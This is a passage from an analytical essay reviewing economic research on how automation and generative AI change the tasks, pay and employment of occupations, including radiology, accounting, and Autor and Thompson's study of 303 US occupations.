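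In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives three reasons why the tasks in a job may be hard to separate. First, firms often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A manager at a Chinese customer service company, which had used a specialised AI model for two years, said that separating routine queries from delicate ones would mean switching too often between AI and people. Second, doing one task may make someone better at another, as when a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan more accurately. Third, if AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for all of it.

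Garicano's example of a weak bundle is the travel agent's job. Online booking took over the searching and ticketing, and employment of US travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano attributes the rise to agents who moved on to planning expensive trips for a fee, although the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

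Garicano uses accountants as an example of a strong bundle. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation in 2013, but the United States still has 1.6 million of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5 per cent by 2034 and the number of accounting clerks to fall by 6 per cent. Garicano argues that this is because accountants apply tax law to particular clients and take legal responsibility for the audits they sign, whereas recording transactions is easy to separate from other work.

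These examples come from jobs whose outcomes are already known. To predict what will happen to other jobs, researchers would have to measure how hard their tasks are to separate before AI takes over any of them. According to Markus' Academy's talk summary *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), good research on which bundles of tasks will survive is still lacking.

In the same talk, Garicano said the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation. If coordinating people with AI becomes easy, machines take over more of the job and many more people can do what is left, so pay collapses. This matches Autor and Thompson's prediction for occupations that lose their hardest task, but only if the tasks can be separated. In a strong bundle, workers must still be able to do the hard task after AI has learned to do it, so the job does not open to less skilled people. A licence that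 still requires the skill after the task is automated has much the same effect.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton declared that "people should stop training radiologists now". Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that by 2025 regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

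Part of the explanation is radiologists' other duties, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The share is probably higher for a typical radiologist because, as a reader of the article commented, the study's total included meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never do.

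Even if the 36 per cent figure is right, radiologists' other duties can't explain why demand for them grew. A hospital whose AI did all the reading would need about a third fewer radiologists, unless it did more scans or the radiologists spent longer on their other work.

Demand for scans grew quickly when an earlier technology made them easier to read. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital this raised radiologists' productivity within a year by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent. A hospital with these productivity gains and 60 per cent more scans of each type would have needed about 26 per cent more radiologist time for X-rays but 19 per cent less for CT scans. For radiologists to keep all their work, the number of CT scans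 would have had to grow faster than the average for all scans. This is plausible because quicker results made whole-body CT scans common after serious accidents.

Law and insurance have also kept the job's tasks together. US regulators require a doctor to read the scan and sign the report unless a tool meets a much higher standard for working alone. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes without a doctor. This makes radiology a stronger bundle than the work itself requires, so a change in the rules could weaken the bundle even if the technology stayed the same.

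Experiments give mixed support to the idea that the same person should combine AI's reading with knowledge of the patient. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, as Garicano's argument implies. AI predictions did not, on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Giving each case either to a radiologist or to AI usually worked best.

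*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable, but this relationship reversed when radiologists saw AI predictions. So adding AI may reduce the benefit of having one person do the whole job.

A hospital can also divide work between AI and radiologists by case instead of by task. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes a study in which AI screened mammograms first and passed ambiguous or high-risk cases to radiologists. By the researchers' calculations, which included the cost of possible lawsuits, this cut costs by up to 30.1 per cent and performed better than either radiologists or AI alone. Each radiologist would do the same tasks as before but on harder cases, and the hospital would need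 fewer hours of reading from radiologists unless the number of scans grew.

### Workers with different strengths

Autor and Thompson rank skills on a single scale, which implies that someone who can do the hardest task in an office can do all the others. In practice, a clerk who is excellent with records may be poor with customers, and a colleague may have the opposite strengths. Neither clerk ranks above the other, so automating part of their shared job can help one and harm the other.

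Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, built a model in which each worker has a separate level of skill in each of 38 kinds of task. Every occupation gives these tasks different weights, equal to the shares of time that its workers spend on them. Apart from random variation, a worker's pay in an occupation is

log pay = occupation's base pay + sum of (task's weight × worker's log skill in the task)

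Workers choose occupations mainly for the pay, so they tend to end up in jobs that give a lot of weight to what they do best. When machines take over a task, its weight falls to zero and the other weights rise in proportion. If the weights in an occupation are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, for example, and machines take over the first task, the others become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. For someone who stays in the occupation, the effect is

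change in log pay = change in base pay + weight of automated task × (average log skill in the other tasks − log skill in the automated task)

where the average uses the new weights. Suppose base pay does not change and the automated task had a weight of 0.2. A worker whose log skill in it is 0.5 above the average for the other tasks loses about 10 per cent. A colleague whose log skill in it is 0.5 below that average gains about 10 per cent.

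To apply the model, Freund and Mann needed to know how people divide their time and how good they are at each task. They grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET into the 38 kinds. They then had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind, and checked the results against workers' own reports. One kind of task took up more than half the time in only 2 per cent of occupations.

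They inferred skills from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has followed the pay and jobs of the same Americans for decades. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and reports. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and the difference in their pay as an economist shows how well they write. The jobs people never choose also provide evidence about their skills, because someone who was very good at coding would probably have become an engineer.

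Freund and Mann then calculated what would happen if AI took over all processing and analysis of records, the kind of task most exposed to language models. Financial clerks and record clerks do a lot of it. The effects differed between groups of workers:

- People who were especially good with records had chosen these jobs for that reason. They tended to leave for their next-best occupation and took large pay cuts.
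- People who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work tended to stay, and their pay rose because they could spend more time on what they did well.
- People whose weakness with records had kept them out of these occupations moved in, and gained the most.

Lawyers divided in the same way. Those who stayed and gained were mostly strong in communication and negotiation, not in analysing documents.

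In Freund and Mann's model, average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, even though the people who had worked there before AI lost on average. The average rose largely because many of the workers were new, and they were better suited to the remaining work than the people they replaced. In Autor and Thompson's model, newcomers are less expert and their arrival drives pay down. Freund and Mann's newcomers cannot drive pay down, because this version of their model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed however many people enter it, so the rise in average pay is partly a result of that assumption.

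A revised version, *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026), lets these prices change, and several results differ. It also changes the scenario, so not all the differences come from prices.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an occupation's output | Fixed | Falls when the occupation produces more |
| What AI takes over | All of one kind of task | Part of each kind, depending on its exposure |
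| Average effect on existing workers | Worse with more exposure | Gains at moderate exposure, losses at high exposure |
| Largest gains | People who move into exposed occupations | People who stay in highly exposed occupations |
| Largest losses | People who leave exposed occupations | People who stay in highly exposed occupations |

The last row is uncertain because a supplementary slide in the 2026 version still shows the largest losses among people who leave. In the main account, many of the workers who lose out stay because AI also lowers what they could earn in the jobs they would most naturally move to, which use similar skills.

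In the revised version, moderate exposure to AI helps workers because AI takes over a task that most people in the occupation are not especially good at, so they can concentrate on their strengths. At high exposure, AI takes over the work that drew them to the occupation. This pattern disappeared when Freund and Mann kept the task weights fixed, so that jobs did not change.

AI also raises the reward for social skills and lowers it for analytical skills, which are more common among high earners. Low earners therefore gain slightly more than high earners, although pay changes by no more than about 3 per cent on average at any pay level. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) likewise find that AI narrows the gap in pay. Less skilled workers face the highest costs of adopting it, which reduces this effect but does not reverse it.

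These are projections of what would happen if AI took over certain tasks. The model reproduces some past changes, including the rising reward for social skills since 2000, but it matches people's careers less well. In the 2025 version, only 18 per cent of workers stay in their occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 per cent in the survey, because the model has no barriers to changing occupation. Freund and Mann acknowledge that this may exaggerate the gains of people who switch. German evidence on industrial robots fits the broad pattern, since workers who stayed with their firms tended to gain and those who left tended to lose.

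Even when skills differ in kind, automation should still let people who lacked the automated skill enter an occupation, and it should still leave those who relied on that skill worse off. But the prediction that everyone in an occupation gains or loses together no longer holds. An occupation's exposure to automation, or even the change in its average pay, may be a poor predictor of what happens to a particular worker.

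### Learning from experts

Freund and Mann assume that people's skills stay the same, so they apply their results only to the first three to five years after a change. Over a longer period, a profession needs new experts to replace those who retire. Many professions train them by giving juniors the easier work. Junior lawyers review documents and junior bankers fill in financial models, and both watch how senior colleagues use the results. If machines do this work, firms may hire fewer juniors and later run short of experts.

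The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts. Each year 40 retire, and 40 juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. If firms cut their hiring of juniors by a quarter, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for five years and then falls by 10 a year, reaching 900 fifteen years after the cut. Automating easy tasks can thus shrink the pool of qualified people, which it cannot do in Autor and Thompson's formal model.

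Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automation can damage training even if every junior still finds a job, because it can change whom they learn from. The model concerns tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that people pick up by working with an expert and can't easily learn from a manual. It works as follows:

1. People spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts.
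2. Each expert who runs a project needs N routine tasks done. Machines do I of them and novices do the other N − I, which requires N − I novices.
3. Novices become as skilled as the expert they worked for.
4. There are as many experts as novices and each project needs more than one novice, so only the best experts can run projects. Their share of all experts is 1/(N − I).

Suppose each project needs four novices, so the best quarter of experts train the whole next generation. Machines then take over enough tasks to halve the number of novices per project. The best quarter now need only half the novices, and the next quarter hire the rest. Output rises at once, because machines are more productive than novices at the automated tasks and more experts can run projects. But half the novices now learn from less skilled experts and become less skilled mentors themselves.

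In this model, long-run growth depends on how many novices each active expert trains and how rare the most skilled experts are. Suppose that each doubling of skill makes experts at or above that level 16 times rarer. Output then grows in the long run by a factor of (N − I)^(1/4) each generation, where N − I is the number of novices per active expert. That is growth of 41 per cent with four novices per expert and 19 per cent with two. If automation cut the number from four to two but initially raised output by 50 per cent, output would be about 6 per cent higher than without automation after two generations and about 11 per cent lower after three, or 60 years if each half of a career lasts 20 years.

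Novices would be willing to pay to train with one of the best experts, because it raises their later earnings. In the model, however, they have no savings and cannot borrow, since a lender can't repossess knowledge. Their wages also can't fall below zero. They can therefore pay for training only by working for little, which Ide compares with the long hours of junior investment bankers. Routine work is all they have to offer, and automation reduces its value. The best experts give up training places without fully accounting for their value to later generations.

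This is why automation can leave present and future generations worse off overall in the model. If novices could borrow against their future earnings, they could pay to keep the most valuable places.

Growth also need not slow if automation saves experts enough time to run more projects. In the example, an expert who trained four novices on one project would have to run more than two projects to train more than four. Ide thought in mid-2026 that generative AI had not yet had such a large effect, either because it saved too little time or because experts can supervise only so much at once.

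New technology speeds up growth if it creates additional tasks for novices, because the best experts then hire more novices. If it just makes novices or machines better at tasks they already do, it raises long-run growth only when it also lets experts run more projects.

Autor and Thompson predict that automating easier work benefits people who are already experts. The same happens in Ide's model, at least at first. Output rises and expertise becomes more valuable. But Autor and Thompson's model takes the supply of expertise as given, so it cannot show whether the next generation will be as capable as this one.

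There is good evidence that juniors learn from experienced colleagues. Ide cites a study of a large US company whose offices closed and later reopened. Younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code and were more likely to get better job offers elsewhere. There is little direct evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors. Press reports suggest that some graduates are taking jobs at medium-sized firms that previously struggled to attract them. Counts of young people in work would not show this move because these graduates still have jobs.

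## Pay and employment in US occupations, 1980 to 2018

To test their predictions, Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise each occupation required around 1980 and in 2018, and which tasks it had gained and lost in between. No survey records this, so they used two official catalogues of American jobs, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* of 1977 and the 2018 release of O*NET. They then compared their estimates with pay and employment in the 1980 census and the 2018 American Community Survey, using 303 occupations that cover almost all civilian workers.

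### Scoring expertise by the rarity of words

Their measure of expertise rests on an idea from neuroscience called the efficient coding hypothesis. People who often discuss a specialised subject save time by using special words for it, although outsiders may not understand them. Two economists at a conference will say "elasticity", but if they met on a plane, they would explain the idea in ordinary words until they learned that they were both economists. A word that is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one field is therefore a sign of specialised knowledge. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is a much weaker sign because it appears in law, medicine and literature.

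The Standard Frequency Index (SFI) combines both properties:

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is how often a word appears per million words, adjusted downwards if it appears in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "color" is roughly a thousand times as common. The scores come from a guide based on word counts in 60,000 text samples, mostly from what American pupils and students read in the 1980s.

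Autor and Thompson subtracted each score from 100, so that rarer words score higher, and averaged the words in each task description. They then averaged the tasks in each job title and combined the titles into occupations. They rescaled the results so that the average worker's occupation in 1980 scored 0 and the standard deviation across occupations was 1. The average score over the two years is −0.41 for proofreaders and 0.91 for electricians.

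Some words, such as "mop", are rare in print but familiar to everyone. To limit this problem, the researchers used a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. They capped the scores of listed words that looked very expert and raised the scores of unlisted words that looked very inexpert.

Occupations with higher expertise scores pay more. One standard deviation of extra expertise was associated with log pay that was 0.164 (0.014) higher in 1980 and 0.305 (0.018) higher in 2018. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. Adjusting for workers' education lowers the estimates to 0.135 and 0.167, so the measure reflects something beyond years of schooling.

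Scores for individual tasks can be very odd, as these examples show:

| Task | Occupation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Placing product listings where they attract the most online traffic | Online merchants | +4.9 |
| Putting pass or fail stickers on cars | Automobile testers | +2.4 |
| Creating web-based tools for bioinformatics | Bioinformatics scientists | +0.3 |
| Fitting hats on customers | Hat salespeople | −2.6 |
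| Managing in-house communication courses | Public relations and fundraising managers | −3.9 |

The first score may reflect the age of the word guide. "Online" was a rare word in the 1980s, so a task that involves the internet can look expert just because it is new. Executive jobs can look less expert than they are, because their descriptions rely on vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Among managers and executives, a higher score goes with lower pay, by 0.17 (0.10) per standard deviation.

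The measure also seems to score professions too low when their work can be described in ordinary words. In 1980 the average woman with a postgraduate degree worked in an occupation that scored −0.32, while the average man who had not finished high school worked in one that scored −0.07. Many of these women were probably teachers or social workers. Skilled manual trades, by contrast, have specialized words for their tools and materials.

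Autor and Thompson expect such errors to matter less when they compare an occupation with its own past, since vague descriptions of executives are vague in both years. This is reasonable for errors that stay constant, but the comparison doesn't help with errors in the tasks that an occupation gained or lost, which might occur with tasks that involve the internet.

### Sorting tasks into removed, retained and added

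The two catalogues describe the same task in different words, so comparing the texts directly would make almost every task appear to have changed. Autor and Thompson therefore used a language model from OpenAI to turn each description into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as retained if its embedding was within a distance of 0.95 of a 2018 task's embedding, a threshold they chose after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted unmatched 1977 tasks as removed and unmatched 2018 tasks as added.

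Dispatchers, for example, no longer reroute telegraph and submarine cable circuits, a task with an expertise score of 5.8, so their average expertise fell. Proofreaders no longer place the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, a task that scores −6.2, so their average expertise rose. Management support staff gained computer security tasks involving firewalls and encryption.

An invented occupation shows how the calculation works. It has five tasks in 1977, loses one and gains another.

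| | Task scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks in 1977 | −2, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.0 |
| Retained tasks, in the words of 1977 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Retained tasks, in the words of 2018 | 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| All tasks in 2018 | 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, −1.4 | 0.2 |

Removing the easiest task raises average expertise by 0.5, and adding another easy one lowers it by 0.4, for a net increase of 0.1. The calculation excludes the change from 0.5 to 0.6, which comes only from the new wording.

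Autor and Thompson estimate that removing tasks raised file clerks' measured expertise by 0.23 and adding tasks lowered it by 0.28. (Their formal definition implies slightly larger changes, +0.27 and −0.29.) One removed task was operating a keypunch, a machine that recorded data as holes in cards, and one added task was entering data into a computer. Arguably, file clerks kept the same task and changed the machine. The method counts this as one removal and one addition, so the wording of the two descriptions affects the clerks' measured expertise.

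Some independent evidence suggests that the method detects real change. Occupations with a larger share of added tasks also gained more new job titles in the Census Bureau's index.

### Results for the 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then estimated how changes in expertise and task quantity were associated with changes in pay and employment. They compared occupations within 12 broad groups, such as clerical work or transport, so that broader trends, such as a general decline in factory work, would not distort the results.

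| | Change in log pay | Change in log employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by one standard deviation | +0.175 (0.047) | −0.510 (0.199) |
| Task quantity doubles | +0.334 (0.123) | +1.430 (0.523) |

Few occupations came close to doubling their tasks, so the second row is a large extrapolation. For a 10 per cent increase in tasks, the coefficients imply that pay rises by about 3 per cent and employment by 14 or 15 per cent.

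More expertise and more tasks both go with higher pay, but more expertise goes with lower employment and more tasks with higher employment. This is the main evidence that a change in expertise acts like a shift in labor supply, and a change in the number of tasks like a shift in labor demand. If expertise mattered only because it made workers more valuable to employers, occupations that gained expertise should have grown.

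The pay estimate is more certain than the employment estimate. The range within two standard errors of the expertise coefficient is 0.08 to 0.27 for pay and −0.91 to −0.11 for employment. The employment range excludes zero, but it is consistent with anything from a slight decline to a severe one.

A change of one standard deviation is also very large. Measured expertise rose by less than 0.01 standard deviations a decade across all US workers, and by only about 0.03 in clerical work, where it rose fastest. For an occupation that gained 0.1 standard deviations a decade from 1980 to 2018, the coefficients imply pay about 7 per cent higher and employment about 18 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

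Most of the variation between occupations has other causes. The broad groups and task quantity together account for 40 per cent of the variation in pay changes, and adding expertise raises this to 43 per cent. For employment, the share rises from 42 to just under 44 per cent. Errors in the measure must explain some of this weakness, but forecasts of pay in a particular occupation based on these results would often be wrong.

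Another test separates the tasks that occupations lost from those they gained. It covers all 303 occupations for pay and all but four, whose workforces collapsed, for employment.

| | Change in log pay | Change in log employment |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in expertise because tasks disappeared | +0.147 (0.051) | −0.716 (0.204) |
| Rise in expertise because tasks arrived | +0.255 (0.088) | −0.144 (0.348) |
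| Larger share of tasks removed | −0.230 (0.141) | −1.419 (0.559) |
| Larger share of tasks added | +0.549 (0.206) | +0.879 (0.818) |

All eight estimates have the sign that Autor and Thompson predicted. For pay, it makes little difference whether expertise rose because an occupation lost easy tasks or because it gained hard ones. (One sentence in the published article reverses the direction of these pay effects, but its tables and charts show clearly that pay rises with expertise.)

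The employment evidence comes almost entirely from removed tasks. The estimate for added tasks is small and so imprecise that it is compatible with a large fall, no change or a substantial rise. Autor and Thompson report that it does not differ significantly from the estimate for removed tasks, but with a standard error of 0.348, only a very large difference would have been significant. This matters for their theory because the evidence is weakest for occupations that gain a harder task, the one case in which clearly fewer people qualify.

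These results are correlations. Employers might have simplified a job because workers were scarce, or added duties because they could already attract capable people. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers needed to find tasks that disappeared for reasons that did not depend on pay or employment in each occupation.

### The routine-task puzzle

The automation of routine tasks by computers was such a reason, because it became possible everywhere at about the same time. Many studies had found that employment in routine occupations shrank across the industrialised countries. Pay in these occupations did not consistently fall, which was a long-standing puzzle, because if demand for these workers fell, their pay should have fallen too.

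Autor and Thompson argue that automating routine tasks lowered pay in occupations where those tasks were the expert part of the work and raised it where they were the inexpert part. The two effects would partly cancel out in an average across both groups.

They used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to classify every task as routine, abstract or manual, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 tasks they checked. Routine tasks made up 50 per cent of all tasks in 1977, 66 per cent of those that later disappeared and 17 per cent of those that were added. The difference is much smaller when larger occupations count for more, with routine tasks making up 42 per cent of the total and 46 per cent of the removals. The automation of routine work was therefore less dominant in the jobs most people held than in the simple count of tasks.

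For each occupation, the researchers calculated how removing all its 1977 routine tasks would have changed its average expertise. Suppose two occupations both have an average score of 0 and routine tasks make up half of each, so a forecast based on exposure would treat them alike. In the first, the routine tasks average −0.4 and the others +0.4, so removing the routine tasks would raise average expertise by 0.4. In the second, the scores are reversed, so removing the routine tasks would lower it by 0.4.

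The prediction uses only the descriptions from 1977, so later changes in pay or employment cannot have influenced it. It loosely matched what happened. A predicted rise of one standard deviation went with an actual rise of 0.039 (0.011). Occupations with more routine tasks tended to gain expertise, which suggests that routine work was more often the easy part of a job than the hard part.

The next table shows how the predictions relate to pay and employment. Three of the 303 occupations (typists, mail carriers and bank tellers) are left out because all their tasks in 1977 were routine, so no tasks would have remained to score.

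| | Log pay, 300 occupations | Log employment, 300 occupations | Log employment, 296 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rise in expertise | +0.053 (0.009) | −0.016 (0.040) | −0.163 (0.041) |
| Share of tasks that were routine | −0.103 (0.041) | −0.002 (0.187) | +0.040 (0.169) |

The pay result is good evidence for the proposed solution to the pay half of the puzzle. The estimate is almost six times its standard error, and it changes little, to 0.046 (0.010), when the researchers drop the four collapsing occupations. Among occupations with predicted losses, and separately among those with predicted gains, a difference of one standard deviation in the prediction went with a difference of about 0.05 in log pay.

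The employment results are less clear. A larger share of routine tasks had no detectable effect on an occupation's employment in any of the researchers' samples. This is surprising if losing tasks reduces demand for workers, but the standard errors are too large to rule out a sizeable effect. The predicted change in expertise had a detectable effect on employment only after the researchers removed four occupations from the data.

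### The four occupations that collapsed

The four are telephone operators, office machine operators who do not fit another category, miscellaneous textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. Autor and Thompson attribute their collapse to automation and international trade. They point out that these occupations do not fit their model, which assumes that every job contains some tasks machines cannot do.

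Dropping them changes the employment estimate from −0.016 to −0.163. The standard error is practically the same in both samples, although Autor and Thompson describe the change as a gain in precision. The full sample gives a range of about −0.10 to +0.06, which is well above −0.163.

The reason four occupations have so much influence can be roughly inferred. Adding them back weakens a negative relationship, and steep job losses can do this only in occupations with low predicted changes in expertise. As a group, then, these were jobs in which routine work was comparatively expert. According to the theory, they should have opened to less expert workers and done relatively well. Instead, most of the work went to machines or foreign factories, leaving little for newcomers to do.

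Excluding the four occupations is hard to justify in a test of the theory. The researchers chose them because their employment had fallen so far, and employment is the outcome being explained. Removing cases because of their outcomes can produce a relationship that does not exist in the full data. A rule based on the 1977 descriptions would avoid this problem, because it would exclude occupations such as typists and bank tellers for what the jobs consisted of, regardless of what happened to them afterwards.

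The data do support the more modest claim that, among occupations machines only partly automated, those that stood to gain expertise lost workers relative to those that stood to lose it. But this rule works only for jobs that keep a substantial amount of human work, and in 1980 nobody could have known for certain which occupations would survive. Anyone predicting the effects of a new technology faces the same difficulty.

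The simpler correlation between expertise and employment is negative both with all 303 occupations, at −0.510 (0.199), and without the four, at −0.589 (0.184). But the attempt to show that automation caused this relationship succeeds only in the smaller sample.

The sizes of the estimates raise another doubt. A predicted rise of one standard deviation brought an actual rise of only 0.039. If the earlier coefficients are right, that should have raised log pay by about 0.007 (0.175 × 0.039) and lowered log employment by about 0.020. The full-sample employment estimate of −0.016 is close to this, but its standard error of 0.040 is too large to distinguish such a small effect from zero. The pay estimate of 0.053 is nearly eight times the expected size.

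Errors in the expertise measure might explain the difference in pay, since random errors would push the earlier coefficients towards zero. But the employment effect should then also have been about eight times larger, at around −0.15, and the full sample shows no such effect. Alternatively, occupations with predicted gains may have done well for reasons largely unrelated to losing their routine tasks.

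One possible explanation is the growing reward for skill across the economy. The extra pay associated with one standard deviation more expertise nearly doubled between 1980 and 2018, and much of the increase disappears after adjusting for education. If occupations with expert non-routine tasks employed more graduates, pay in those occupations would have risen even if software had automated none of their routine work. Comparing occupations within 12 broad groups removes some of this effect but probably not all, and the regressions for changes in pay do not adjust for education.

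### Saturated demand and a changing workforce

Saturated demand does not easily explain the wider pattern on its own, although Autor and Thompson concede that it plausibly explains the decline in accounting clerks. It would reduce employment wherever automation raised productivity, whether automation replaced the easy tasks or the hard ones. In the data, occupations that lost expert tasks gained employment relative to other occupations. Saturation could produce this only if demand happened to be saturated mainly in the occupations that lost easy tasks.

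Both explanations might still apply at once, with fewer people qualifying for an occupation and customers wanting less of what it produces. Separating them would require data on the price and quantity of each occupation's output, which the data on the 303 occupations do not include. Scarce expertise should have made bookkeeping, for example, more expensive than it would otherwise have been, while saturation should have made it cheaper.

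Changes in who holds a job are harder to rule out as an explanation for the changes in pay. The pay figures are averages for whoever held the job each year, and Autor and Thompson's estimates were too imprecise to separate the effect of these changes in workers from changes in pay for similar workers.

The share of clerical workers with a college degree rose from under 10 per cent in 1980 to about 23 per cent in 2018. The expertise theory would explain this rise if the work had become harder and employers needed more capable people. A larger supply of graduates could also explain it, since the share of all workers with a degree rose from 20 to about 36 per cent. In either case, a rise in an occupation's average pay is weak evidence that the people who worked in it in 1980 gained from automation.

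### Automating jobs that pay above the market rate

Automation can also lower pay by removing what economists call a rent, the amount by which a worker's wage exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union contracts, licences, bargaining, or employers who pay more to encourage effort. Higher pay for rare skills or unpleasant work is not a rent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms have a particular incentive to automate jobs with high rents, meaning pay above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory pays $27 an hour to people who could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $22. Installing the machine saves the factory $5 an hour, but the displaced workers move to jobs at $20 and lose $7. Together they are $2 an hour worse off, because the machine uses $22 of resources to replace labour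 that would produce only $20 elsewhere. If the factory had paid $20, it would not have bought the machine.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how often this happens by comparing changes in pay between 1980 and 2016 in 500 demographic groups of US workers with the share of each group's tasks that automation had taken over. They assumed that people in the lower part of a group's pay range earn no rents, so a fall in their pay shows the ordinary effect of lower demand. Any additional fall among better-paid people in the same group would then be a loss of rents.

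Pay fell further in the upper part of a group's wage range. In a group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks, wages between the 5th and 40th percentiles fell by about 16 per cent relative to other groups, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30 per cent. At the very top, the fall was similar to that at the bottom. After the researchers adjusted for education, sex and changes in industry, lost rents accounted for about a fifth of the fall in an exposed group's average pay. The result was similar, though somewhat smaller, when they allowed for differences in job quality.

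A second method gave similar results. Acemoglu and Restrepo identified jobs with high rents from three signs: they paid similar workers more than other jobs did, people laid off from them took large pay cuts, and few people quit. Groups more exposed to automation moved out of these jobs faster. On average, the jobs that automation took away had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

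These losses may have wasted much of the benefit of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 per cent between 1980 and 2016, but that moving people into less productive jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of the gain. They also attribute 52 per cent of the growth in pay inequality between groups to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents.

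Lost rents could explain part of what Autor and Thompson found. If well-paid unionised work also tended to have technical descriptions, an occupation that lost such work would appear to lose expertise, and its average pay would fall. But rents explain the employment results less well. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation removes people from jobs with high rents, so an occupation that loses such work should shrink. Autor and Thompson found instead that occupations that lost expert tasks grew relative to others.

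The same evidence also fits the opposite interpretation, that the better-paid members of a group earned more because they had a skill that machines later replaced. The larger fall in their pay would then reflect lost expertise. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow some people in a group to be more productive than others, but assume that all have the same relative strengths. Low quit rates and large losses after a layoff are also ambiguous, since we would expect them in a job that overpays people or in one that uses a skill with no value elsewhere.

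The two studies cannot settle this because one follows occupations and the other follows demographic groups. A direct comparison would need measures of both rents and expertise for the same jobs. The distinction matters for policy because customers gain from work that is easier to provide when pay falls because a rare skill is no longer needed. If pay falls because a firm has avoided paying a high wage, the firm can gain less than its workers lose.

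### Evidence from Germany

No one appears to have repeated the analysis of the 303 occupations with a different measure of expertise or in another country. The closest evidence comes from Germany, where vocational training follows legally binding curricula. *Expertise at Work* (2025) uses text analysis to link five decades of revisions to these curricula with breakthrough technologies. It finds that technological change leads to revisions, so training responds when a job begins to require different skills.

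*The Supply of Expertise* (vom Baur, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used records that link workers to their employers. People who trained under a revised curriculum earned more than those who trained under the old one, especially in occupations more exposed to new technology. They were also more likely to stay in the occupation they had trained for. Wages fell for older workers already in these occupations, which vom Baur and colleagues interpret as a sign that their skills had become obsolete.

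This evidence supports the idea that new expertise earns higher pay. Because the records identify individual workers, it also avoids some of the problems of comparing averages. It does not test whether employment falls in occupations that come to require more expertise, and it concerns the addition of new skills, where the US employment data were least informative.

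## Generative AI: the tasks it takes, and pay and employment so far

The data on the 303 occupations end in 2018, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To apply Autor and Thompson's account to generative AI, we need to know whether the technology takes over the harder or the easier tasks in each job, and how both pay and employment have changed since. Researchers now have some evidence on each question, but they have rarely studied the two together.

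### The tasks people use AI for

Older software tended to leave people with the harder tasks, because the routine work it took over was more often the easy part of a job. Generative AI may be leaving them with the easier tasks instead. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, matched a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to the task descriptions in O*NET. They estimate that the average task people bring to Claude needs 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 for the average task in the US economy.

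If people stopped doing the tasks in the second group, the average job would become simpler. The remaining work would need an average of 12.8 years of schooling if those tasks made up a quarter of all work, and 12.0 years if they made up half.

O*NET doesn't list how much schooling each task needs, so Appel and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict it from the task's wording, using the usual education of people in each occupation. Legal secretaries typically need 12 years of schooling, but the model predicts 17.7 years for one of their tasks, searching for laws and court decisions relevant to a case, because that task resembles the work of lawyers.

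The average conceals differences between jobs, as these examples show. The numbers are predicted years of schooling.

| Job | Tasks people use Claude for | Tasks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical writer | Analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7); reviewing published material (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) |
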